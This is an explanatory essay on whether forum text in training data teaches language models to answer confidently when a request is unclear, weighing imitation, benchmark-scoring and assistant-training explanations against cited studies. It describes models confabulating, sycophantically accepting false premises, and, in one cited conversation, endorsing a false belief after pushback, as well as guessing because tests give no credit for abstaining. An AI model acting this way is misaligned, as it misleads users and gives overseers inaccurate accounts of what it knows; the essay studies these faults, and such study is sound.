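# Do forum replies teach language models to answer confidently when they are confused?

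## The behaviour in question and how language models are trained

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train these programs further to make chat assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These assistants often answer confidently even when a request is unclear, rests on a mistake or means nothing. One proposed explanation is that the models learned this from online forums, where people reply to posts they have not understood. Rival explanations are that it comes from the statistics and scoring of training, or from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

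Support forums are full of posts like "it stopped working after the update, how do I fix it?" The poster doesn't name the device or the fault. If the poster also guesses, wrongly, that the update ruined the battery, someone might reply in four ways.

- "The update corrupted your index cache. Open the storage settings and choose Rebuild Index." (No such setting exists.)
- "Yes, updates can do that. Order a new battery and fit it like this."
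- "What device is it, and what happens when you switch it on?"
- "I don't know."

The made-up diagnosis is a confabulation, or invented content stated as fact, which much of the literature calls hallucination. The battery reply is sycophantic elaboration, which means accepting a user's mistaken or meaningless premise and building on it. This is one form of sycophancy, siding with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. Neither reply includes a clarifying question, which is a question about what an earlier message meant or left out, asked before answering it. "I don't know" doesn't include one either, but it misleads no one because it is an abstention, in which the speaker declines to give a definite answer.

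These faults often occur together, but each can occur alone. A model asked a clear question about an obscure painter's birthplace may make up a town, even though the question needed no clarification and contained no false theory. Instructions for fitting a battery can be accurate in every line, and even include a question ("which phone, so I can find the right part?"), but still rest on the wrong theory. A reply that recommends restarting the device and looking for a newer update contains no made-up facts and doesn't rely on a false theory, but it doesn't establish what "it" refers to. The forum explanation is mainly about confident engagement under confusion, which both bad replies share. This means giving a substantive, assured reply without having established what was meant or whether it makes sense.

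### Missing information, false premises and nonsense

The word "confusion" covers several situations here, and they call for different replies.

A request is underspecified when it lacks the information needed to choose the right answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) removed the subject from each of 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They gave both versions to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For about a third of the stripped questions, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer. They answered the rest. Among attempted answers, the error rate rose from 39.1% on the complete questions to 52.0% on the stripped ones. Only 27 of the 471 answers to stripped questions stated an assumption or noted the gap, and wrong answers to these questions included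 a hedge such as "I think" about as often as wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%). A reader usually could not have told from the wording that the model had guessed the missing subject. However, every question came with an instruction to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged the models from asking.

Other requests include all the necessary information but contain a false premise, like the battery theory, which a good reply corrects. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a second language model judges whether the reply challenges the false premise, openly or by implication, or continues as if it were true. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that one small model that runs on the user's own device confabulated on 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, but wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. Some of the false-premise questions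 were about things that do not exist. Sycophantic elaboration more or less forces confabulation in these cases, since a reply that accepts that the thing exists has to make up its properties. Three comparable models confabulated less often, by 42 to 62 percentage points, so the rate is not a fixed property of language models.

A language model can accept a false premise even after correcting it, so ignorance does not explain every case. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) gives an example conversation in which the model corrected the belief that swimming straight after a meal causes dangerous stomach cramps, held its position through three rounds of pushback, and then endorsed the belief.

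Finally, a request may have no meaning to recover. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a small Nvidia model's response to a garbled string of characters. The model wrote "I should ask for clarification", then discussed corrupted files and character encodings for more than 19,000 further tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) until it hit the length limit. This is an extreme case from a study of such cases, so it illustrates the behaviour but doesn't show how common it is.

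### What a model sees at each stage

Developers train a model in stages, and the rival explanations put the blame on different ones.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model works through a huge corpus of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that does come next more probable. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so it is zero for a probability of one and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. It doesn't depend on whether the text is true or helpful. If a page in the corpus has the update question followed by a confident wrong answer, the model lowers its penalty by predicting that answer.

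Most developers keep their corpora private, but the Allen Institute for AI released the training data for the model family described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The pretraining mix holds about 6 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. Forum text (posts, replies and comments) can enter a corpus through the general web crawl, and some developers also add it as a separate source. For example, the small model in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) was trained on a mix that was 2% Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Forums can also shape the rest of the corpus. The Olmo 3 team scored web pages with a quality classifier whose examples of good text included ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

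A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. A base model has been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant. It continues the text it is given. After the update question, it might produce an answer, a second complaint from another poster, or a moderator's note closing the thread.

In practice the boundary is blurred. Before Olmo 3 counts as a base model, it goes through "midtraining" on 100 billion more tokens, and the team deliberately included example instructions with responses and written-out reasoning in that mix. Another 5.9% of the mix comes from Reddit threads that the team had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite as multiple-choice questions, which keeps the facts but removes most of the conversation. So when a recent base model answers a vague question with confidence, raw web text is not the only possible cause.

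Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model sees example requests paired with the responses it should give. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a recipe in which the penalty covers only the assistant's tokens. An example with a vague request therefore directly trains the model how to respond to one.

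The next stage is preference optimization, in which the model is given two responses to the same request and training makes the one judged better more likely than the one judged worse. The judgement can be based on which model wrote each response, without a person reading either. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used pairs in which the preferred response came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a related model with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the model being trained learns from the gap in quality. Such a label does not directly reflect whether either response showed an understanding of the request. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and a score determines which of them become more likely.

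The Instella report gives the amounts for a complete pipeline:

| Stage | What the model sees | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, mathematics, code, science, and some text in the style of SFT examples | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected science and reasoning text, including instructions | About 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, then mathematics and code | About 214 billion tokens |
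| SFT | Requests with model responses | About 2.9 million examples |
| Preference optimization | Pairs of better and worse responses | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning (first part) | Requests with instructions that a program can check | 29,800 requests |

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it comes last and directly trains how the model replies to a request, so the last column should not be read as a measure of each stage's influence.

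### Why people check

The idea that an answer should wait for understanding comes from research on human conversation. In *Contributing to Discourse*, the psychologists Clark and Schaefer (1989) argued that uttering a sentence is not enough to tell somebody something. People in a conversation have a common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they take each other to share. A remark becomes part of it only once both sides believe that the listener has understood "well enough for current purposes". This happens in two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood.

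Their examples come from recordings of casual British conversation. In one, a man asks how much time off Norman gets. His partner says "pardon", hears the question again, says "oh" and only then answers. In another, a speaker asks what to do about "this boy", and the partner checks the name first ("Duveen?"). Clark and Schaefer distinguish between failing to notice an utterance, noticing it without hearing it properly, hearing it without understanding it, and understanding it. The person who says "pardon" has not heard properly, whereas the person who asks "Duveen?" has heard but is unsure who is meant. A language model receives a typed message intact, so its trouble is nearly always with understanding, as in the second example.

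Answering straight away is evidence of understanding. Clark and Schaefer point out that a person who answers has passed up the chance to ask for clarification, has treated the utterance as a question, and has shown which question they took it to be. The invented diagnosis therefore gives the poster reason to think that the replier understood the problem, as well as misleading them about the cache.

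People who are unsure usually check, because checking takes less effort than sorting out a misunderstanding later. Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that partners try to minimise the work they do between them, and that misunderstandings tend to snowball if nobody repairs them early. In conversation, a check such as "Duveen?" takes a second. In letters and email, the two sides are not present at the same time, and a repair that relies on the other person takes much more effort. Clark and Brennan do not analyse forums, but a forum thread is like email in this respect. Someone who asks "which device?" may wait a day for the answer or never get one, while guessing takes little effort. This is a reason to expect less checking on forums than in talk, but it does not carry over well to a chat assistant, whose user is usually still at the keyboard.

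Researchers have since turned these ideas into behaviours they can count. A grounding act is a conversational move that checks or shows shared understanding. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, track clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments such as "I see". In one of their examples, a student describes being the leader of the class, and the human teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" Given the same conversation up to that point, GPT-3.5 congratulated the student. To tell clarifying questions from follow-ups, they use an existing test, which is to put "O.K." in front of the question. If the result sounds awkward, the question is probably a clarification. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, add the overresponse, a reply that supplies more than the user reasonably asked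 for. An overresponse can cover several possible meanings at once, and in the logs they studied, assistants overresponded far more often than they asked clarifying questions.

### What it would mean for forum data to contribute

The claim that forum data contributes to the behaviour is causal. It means that if the forum text used in training were different and all else were equal, the finished assistant would behave differently. The direct test is a data ablation, in which researchers train otherwise matched models with and without some data to measure its effect. Finding hasty replies on Reddit, or an assistant that sounds like a forum regular, does not establish the claim.

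Ettinger and colleagues run a small version of this test, called a "microanneal", to choose their training data. In the standard set-up, they continue training a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of the candidate dataset and 5 billion of web text, then compare it with a checkpoint that got 10 billion tokens of web text. The rewritten Reddit questions raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 3 points. This is the right kind of comparison, but it measures exam performance before post-training, and the claim about forums concerns how the finished assistant behaves in conversation. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* continues a comparison through post-training, putting a treated OLMo 2 model and its control through SFT, preference optimization and reinforcement learning with the same settings.

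Removing forum text while keeping all else equal is difficult. Something has to replace it, and if the replacement is ordinary web crawl, it may include other forum pages. Removing Reddit from a corpus like Olmo 3's would also leave in place a quality classifier trained partly on Reddit answers. And where the responses used in post-training come from other models, as in the Instella preference pairs, those models may have learned from forums. An ablation that holds post-training fixed leaves that influence in both arms, so it could show no difference even if forum text had affected the behaviour through those other models.

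There are three competing explanations, though more than one could be partly right. The imitation view is that models answer without understanding because they learned from forum text that confusing posts get confident replies. The scoring view is that models guess because of the statistics of learning from text and because of tests that, in Sadi and colleagues' summary of the argument, give no credit for abstaining. The assistant-training view, which Shaikh and colleagues hypothesised in 2023, is that SFT and preference optimization train models to act on instructions immediately, and so to presume common ground without establishing it.

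## The view that models imitate forum replies

The imitation view follows from how pretraining works. A model minimizes its average penalty by giving each continuation the probability it has in contexts of that kind. If the corpus contains millions of posts followed by replies, the model learns which replies tend to follow which posts. When a user later types something muddled, the model writes the kind of text that tends to follow muddled posts, and it can do this without working out whether it has understood the user.

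On the imitation view, forum replies are a badly skewed sample of readers' reactions to a confusing post, because most people who can't follow a post go and read something else instead of replying "I can't follow this". Copying the replies would do less harm if the sample were fair.

### Silence leaves no text

Suppose 1,000 people read the post about the thing that "stopped working after the update". Of these, 900 have no idea what it is about and move on, 70 write an answer, and 30 ask something like "which device?" (These numbers are made up to show the arithmetic.) Nine readers in ten were lost, yet the thread holds 70 answers, 30 questions and no trace of the 900. The share of answers among the replies is

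P(answer | someone replied) = 70 / (70 + 30) = 0.7

A model learns from such threads by reducing its pretraining penalty. For simplicity, this example counts each reply as an answer or a question and ignores its wording. A model that matches the replies, with a probability of 0.7 for an answer and 0.3 for a question, has the lowest possible average penalty, −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. A model that mirrors the readers, with 0.9 for a reply admitting confusion, 0.07 for an answer and 0.03 for a question, has an average penalty of about 2.91. Training would push this second model away from admitting confusion, even though confusion was by far the most common reaction to the post.

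Forum readers can skip a post, so every reply comes from someone who chose to write it. A chat assistant learns from these replies but has to respond to every message, including those that most forum readers would have skipped.

Posts that baffle everybody get no replies, and they can drop out of the data. Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues (2019), in *A Repository of Conversational Datasets*, turned 3.7 billion Reddit comments into about 727 million training examples for chatbots. Each example pairs a comment with the comments it responds to, so a post without replies produces no example. Their scripts also discard any reply shorter than nine characters, which would remove "Duveen?", the name check in Clark and Schaefer's recordings. A general web crawl may pick up the page with the unanswered post, but that page still contains no example of a reader being confused.

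There is some direct evidence that confused readers keep quiet. In *Why Users of Yahoo! Answers Do Not Answer Questions*, Dearman and Truong (2010) surveyed 135 active members of the site and asked each for five reasons they might read a question and not answer it. Of the 595 reasons collected, 90 concerned how the question was written, including that it "makes no sense" or leaves out necessary information. Another 107 concerned the member's own time, effort and expertise, including not knowing the answer. The largest group (230) concerned the content, such as questions meant to stir up a fight. Dearman and Truong caution that these counts show what people mentioned, not how often each reason applies. The members surveyed answered about 87 questions a week on average, so the survey missed people who read but never post, who presumably make up much of the silent majority.

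In the same survey, however, most members said they answer some questions without knowing the answer. On a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), they rated "I know the answer" at 5.80 on average, and not knowing it but being able to "find or otherwise provide" one at 4.70. Some of that is looking things up, as a good replier should.

The 70 answers in the example could come from people who guessed or from people who understood the post, perhaps because they own the same device and had the same fault. The selection effect occurs in both cases. The model learns to bluff from the guesses, and from the informed answers it learns a confident tone that it then uses on posts it doesn't understand. Cleaning the data would not obviously help, since a forum made up entirely of excellent answers could teach the same habit. The 30 questions matter more for the argument, because the more clarifying questions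 real archives contain, the more often a model that imitates them faithfully would ask one.

### Evidence from early chatbots

Before ChatGPT, researchers built chatbots whose conversational training came largely from Reddit, so these chatbots show fairly directly what forum text produces. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*) pretrained the best known, BlenderBot, to predict each of 1.5 billion Reddit comments from the thread above it. They then fine-tuned it on much smaller sets of conversations that crowdworkers had written to display personality, empathy and knowledge.

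Roller and colleagues' figures on offensive language help show how closely a model trained on forum replies copies them. A classifier flagged 18.5% of human replies on Reddit as unsafe, and 17.8% of the replies that a small Reddit-only model wrote in the same threads. In one set of crowdworker conversations, the classifier flagged 3.8% of the human replies but 12.1% of the same model's. The model had carried offensive language from Reddit into a setting where it didn't belong, and the imitation view requires confident answering to carry over in the same way. Fine-tuning on the crowdworker conversations reduced the 12.1% to 1.6%, however, so a habit learned from Reddit need not survive later training. The close match with Reddit users also depends on the measure. When Roller and colleagues counted replies containing words from a banned list, the Reddit-only model had fewer than the humans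 in both settings.

When asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier, BlenderBot confidently answered, "Feathers, because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material." In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) tested how common such answers were by asking the fine-tuned version with 2.7 billion parameters trivia questions. Three annotators marked whether each of 5,000 replies was correct and how confident it sounded. The model answered 4.8% of the questions correctly. It answered 29.45% confidently, and only about 14% of those answers were correct.

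The model's 4.8% accuracy is poor, but its replies fit the imitation view less neatly than they first appear to. About 70% of this Reddit-trained model's replies voiced some doubt, although at that accuracy nearly all of them should have. When asked how many von Trapp children there are in *The Sound of Music*, it replied that it wasn't sure, but that it did know the film was based on a novel by James Fenimore Cooper. This mixture of doubt and invention may be partly due to a setting that required every reply to be at least 20 tokens long, which ruled out a bare "I don't know". Roller and colleagues had chosen that minimum because raters found the longer replies more engaging in 83% of comparisons.

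Mielke and colleagues then trained a second model to predict, from BlenderBot's internal state, whether an answer would be right, and used the prediction to choose confident or hesitant wording. Confident replies fell from 1,062 to 72 out of 3,793, and the share of these that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%. A separate model given only the words could predict correctness nearly as well, so much of the signal came from the kind of question. BlenderBot's original tone had reflected little of that signal. This is roughly what one would expect from imitation, since a Reddit user's tone depends partly on what that user knows, which the training text doesn't record. But the study didn't compare BlenderBot with a version trained without Reddit. Its questions were also clear, so it measured confidence without knowledge, which is related to confidence without understanding but not the same.

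More recent work by Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tries to trace stated confidence to particular training texts. They asked open models a factual question, then asked how probable it was that the answer was right. They searched the models' public training data for ten texts resembling the question and answer, and ten resembling the request for a probability. They then estimated which set had more influence on the stated probability by comparing how similarly each text and the model's own response would change the model in training. A ratio below 1 means that generic text about confidence had more influence than text about the subject. The ratio was 0.78 for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 1.42 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model may have learned what statements of confidence look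 like without learning when to make them, but the smaller model's result doesn't support that explanation. Xia and colleagues also note that individual estimates of this kind are sometimes poor predictors of the effect of actual retraining. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments with phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I think", which also suggested that models' stated confidence mimics language in the training set.

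Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, asked whether invented content comes from the data or from the models. They examined three standard datasets in which crowdworkers chat about a topic while looking at a short passage of facts. Two linguists judged 200 human replies from each dataset and 200 replies from each of three models fine-tuned on it. The models were GPT-2, a general language model from OpenAI; DoHA, which processes the passage and the conversation separately; and CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with added controls that steer it towards what the passage supports. The table gives the share of replies that were wholly or partly hallucinated.

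| Dataset | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

The study uses "hallucinated" unusually broadly, for anything the reader could not verify from the passage, even if it is true. More than half of the human cases were opinions, feelings and personal experiences, so a crowdworker who says they love a band counts as hallucinating. The same sentence is an invention when it comes from a model, which has never been to a concert. The study therefore does show how harmless human talk can become confabulation when a model repeats it.

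The models exceeded the human rate in eight of the nine comparisons, though sometimes only by a point or so, whereas pure copying would have matched it. The exception, CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia, kept its rate down largely by reciting the passage whether or not it suited the conversation. Dziri and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the excess, including errors that compound as a model builds on its own words, the method of picking each next word, and habits from internet text in pretraining, but they tested none of them. The data was dialogue between paid crowdworkers, who had a partner to keep entertained, rather than forum text. It supports the general claim that chatbots absorb the habits of the people in their training data, but does not establish whether forums in particular are responsible.

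### Copying misconceptions

The clearest evidence of imitation concerns what models say rather than how they say it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high likelihood on the model's training distribution. GPT-3 may be repeating a falsehood from its training data when it answers that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, whereas it gets 1241 × 123 wrong because it has failed to learn multiplication from that data.

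"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tests models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model tested, GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models were generally the least truthful, and the biggest model in one family scored 17 percentage points below a model 60 times smaller. We would expect this if models imitate human text, because a model that predicts human text better should also predict human mistakes better.

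Another possibility was that the phrasing of the questions caused the large models' errors. To check, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia in the same form, and the larger models did better on these questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference. These results make imitation the more likely explanation for many of the errors, although Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler weakness could be responsible. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, also classifies TruthfulQA under "unwanted imitation".

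The pattern has not lasted. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 follow-up by the team behind the benchmark, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human performance on a version that offers one true and one false answer. Larger base models, which have had no post-training, now seem to do better too. But base models score well below chat models of the same general ability, so post-training evidently removes much of the problem.

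Weaknesses in multiple-choice tests are a reason for caution about these later scores. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. On the two-answer version, where chance would give 50%, *Judging by the Cover* reports a score of 68.9% from six surface features of the answers, such as their length and how much they hedge.

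TruthfulQA is a helpful but limited precedent for the forum explanation. It shows that training a model to predict text can lead it to reproduce human errors that its developers never wanted. But its questions are clear, it counts "I don't know" as truthful, and the false beliefs it tests, such as superstitions about mirrors, circulate far beyond forums. Extending its findings to models that answer confidently when confused requires assuming that models pick up conversational habits the same way they pick up false beliefs.

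### Chatbots that said "I don't know" too often

Neural chatbots of the mid-2010s learned from little besides conversation and had almost the opposite fault. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained one model on film and television subtitles and another on 23 million Twitter exchanges. The phrase "I don't know" appeared in only 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitle data, yet four stock replies made up 32% of the subtitle model's replies. These were "I don't know", "I don't know what you are talking about", a vague objection and an exclamation of surprise. Simple messages such as "How are you doing?" got sensible replies, while more complex ones tended to get the stock phrases. If models imitate conversation, this looks like evidence that they should admit confusion too readily.

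Researchers got rid of the habit deliberately. The 2015 remedy left training alone and changed how the program chose among candidate replies, scoring each one by

log P(reply | message) − λ log P(reply)

The second term penalizes replies that are likely whatever the message was, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A year later, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, built the preference into training. They objected that "I don't know" closes the conversation down. They made a list of eight dull replies, had two copies of the chatbot talk to each other, and rewarded turns that were unlikely to draw a dull reply from the partner. They started these conversations with messages that were especially unlikely to prompt "I don't know what you are talking about". This training gives a chatbot little practice with confusing messages and rewards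 it for keeping the conversation going. According to the assistant-training view, something similar happened later on a larger scale.

A defender of the imitation view can reply that the excess came from how the programs selected replies, not from what the models had learned. Suppose that in the invented thread, the 70 answers all have different wording, while 10 of the 30 questions are identically worded: "which device?" Each answer then has a probability of 0.01, and "which device?" has a probability of 0.1. A program that searches for the most likely reply would write "which device?" every time, even though 70% of the replies are answers. The survey *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) similarly reports that text written by people has a lower probability per word than text generated by models. A program that draws replies at random according to their probability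 should produce "I don't know" about as often as it appears in the program's data.

The kind of conversation also matters. A film character who hears a baffling remark usually has to react on screen, so scripts record confusion that a forum reader would keep private. The subtitle files also don't mark who is speaking, and consecutive lines may belong to different scenes. When a line has no connection to the one before, a vague reply is the safest prediction. The stock phrases were hardly considered admissions of ignorance, since the model's top reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know."

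These are good answers, but they don't fully resolve the objection. Twitter users can ignore a confusing message just as forum readers can, yet the Twitter model still produced "I have no idea what you're talking about". BlenderBot, which was trained on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, hedged more often than not. It seems that a model trained on public conversation can become either hesitant or overconfident, depending on how its developers select replies and what they reward. Forum text might therefore supply the confident style without being the reason assistants adopted it.

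### Which author does the model imitate?

The argument so far has assumed that a model imitates the average replier, but a model will predict a reply better if it uses the context to distinguish between likely writers, such as a careful technician and a bored teenager. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models infer properties of a text's likely author, including beliefs and goals, and that these inferences shape what the models write next.

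In the example, suppose that 80% of the replies come from hasty people, who answer 80% of the time and otherwise ask a question, and 20% come from careful people, who answer only 30% of the time. Together they answer 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), as before. Now suppose that something in the context, such as an earlier careful reply by the same person, raises the probability of a careful author to 90%. The predicted share of answers drops to 35% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3), so the model should ask a question about two times in three. On this account, a model trained on the same forum, where most replies are hasty, can still be careful when the context suggests a careful author.

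Current models certainly have the ability this requires. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that frontier models can identify the author of a text, human or AI, from a single sample. Even the small Reddit-only model that Roller and colleagues tested adapted somewhat to its setting. Its rate of unsafe replies fell from 17.8% on Reddit to 12.1% in crowdworker conversations, though the humans' rate fell much further, from 18.5% to 3.8%. Better inference about authors might also help explain why larger base models stopped doing worse on TruthfulQA, but changes in their training data could account for that too.

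One response is that a short, vague request gives few clues about who will answer it, so the model's prediction stays close to what the average replier would write. For example, "it stopped working after the update, how do I fix it?" reads much like the start of an ordinary support thread. A chat assistant also gets clues from its instructions and from post-training, which teaches it to write as a particular character. But if those clues determine whether the model writes as a careful person or a hasty one, much of the responsibility moves from the forums to the developers who supplied them.

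The selection effect is a better argument for the imitation view, because it applies to careful people too. An expert who can't make sense of a post usually skips it and answers one about a problem they recognise. Expert replies in the corpus therefore come disproportionately from people who understood the post, and the replies sound that way. A model that infers it is writing as a phone technician will tend to write as technicians do about faults they have seen before, even when the post doesn't contain enough information to identify the fault or confirm that the device is a phone.

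## The view that guessing follows from statistics and scoring

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a base model would confabulate even if every sentence in its training text were true, so more accurate text would not be enough to prevent it. Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers judge their models mostly by tests on which a guess scores better than "I don't know". Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps the central theorem and adds an experiment with four commercial models.

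The *Nature* version opens with the obscure and unclear question "What does PGGB stand for?" GPT-5 replied that this depends on context, but offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and Kalai and colleagues note that a reliable human assistant would have said "I don't know" or asked for more context.

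### Why error-free text still leads to errors

A model that can't tell a true birthday from a false one can't reliably write true birthdays either. Kalai and colleagues make this exact with an imaginary test called "Is it valid?", in which the model judges whether statements are valid. They prove that a model that does badly on this test will also make errors when it writes.

A collection of plausible texts is split into a set V of valid texts and a set E of texts that contain an error. The sets contain |V| and |E| texts, respectively. Let p(x) be the probability of text x in the training distribution, which contains no errors, and let p̂(x) be the probability the model gives it. The model's error rate in writing, err, is the sum of p̂(x) over E.

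Half of the items in the imaginary test are valid texts, which turn up as often as they do in the training distribution. The other half are random picks from E. The model judges them by a fixed rule, accepting a text if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise. The share of items it misjudges is err_iiv (for "is it valid"). The theorem is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

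The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately. If the rule accepts an error, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, while the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the rule rejects valid texts, the model gives them little probability, at most |V|/|E| in total. But when δ is small, the model gives the rejected texts as a group about as much probability as they have in the training distribution, so the rest of that probability must go to errors.

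Suppose a model has never read anything about a certain person's birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The rule accepts no dates, so δ is 0. By the theorem, err is then at least 1 − 1/364, which is 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

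A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. If the training text gives the birthday, this model puts all its probability on a reply that the text never contains, so its δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. But pretraining would not produce such a model, because its penalty on every real birthday would be enormous. If δ is not zero, a model can lower its penalty by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted texts up or down together, so training tends to shrink δ. Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often things are true. They add that a finished assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense, since it ought to withhold guesses that a good predictor of text would make.

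### Facts that appear only once

The theorem doesn't determine how often a model will face facts it can't judge. Kalai and Vempala had already estimated this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for "arbitrary" facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. The later work extends their estimate to cover questions and abstentions.

The estimate uses the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. In the simplified setting of the theorem, with at least 99% probability,

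err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − δ − (a term that shrinks as the data grows)

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question. For birthdays 2/|E| is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The number of people mentioned only once is used to estimate how many people the data misses, though the model may well remember the birthdays of those mentioned once. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance that the next item in a sample will be new. If 200 out of 1,000 birthday notices concern people who appear only once, then roughly one in five further notices will concern somebody who hasn't appeared at all, and whose birthday the model can only guess.

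Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved much, by proving that a well-calibrated learning method exists with an error rate close to the singleton rate. They report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship. The relationship also fits the fact that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since training data mentions each capital many times. Invented references fit less well, because a book or paper usually appears on many web pages, so few should be singletons, yet language models are notorious for making references up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles. That may be right, but it is a separate explanation that doesn't follow from the singleton theorem.

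Kalai and colleagues conclude that removing errors from the corpus and including abstentions would not solve most of the problem. Even if every confused forum reader had written "I don't know", a calibrated base model would still guess at birthdays. However, the theorem sets only a minimum error rate, and Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training text to push the rate higher, so forum replies could still add confabulations. The theorem also covers only whether a model states falsehoods, not how sure it sounds when it does, so a model could still learn its facts from encyclopedias and its tone from Reddit.

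### Why guessing pays on tests

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the guessing that remains after post-training to a different cause, which is how developers score their models.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know" or a clarifying question. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving that answer earns p points on average. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining.

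Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column of the table shows how many points each model would score per 100 questions if each wrong answer lost a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

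By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The difference doesn't seem to come from how much the models know. When the question included an instruction to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

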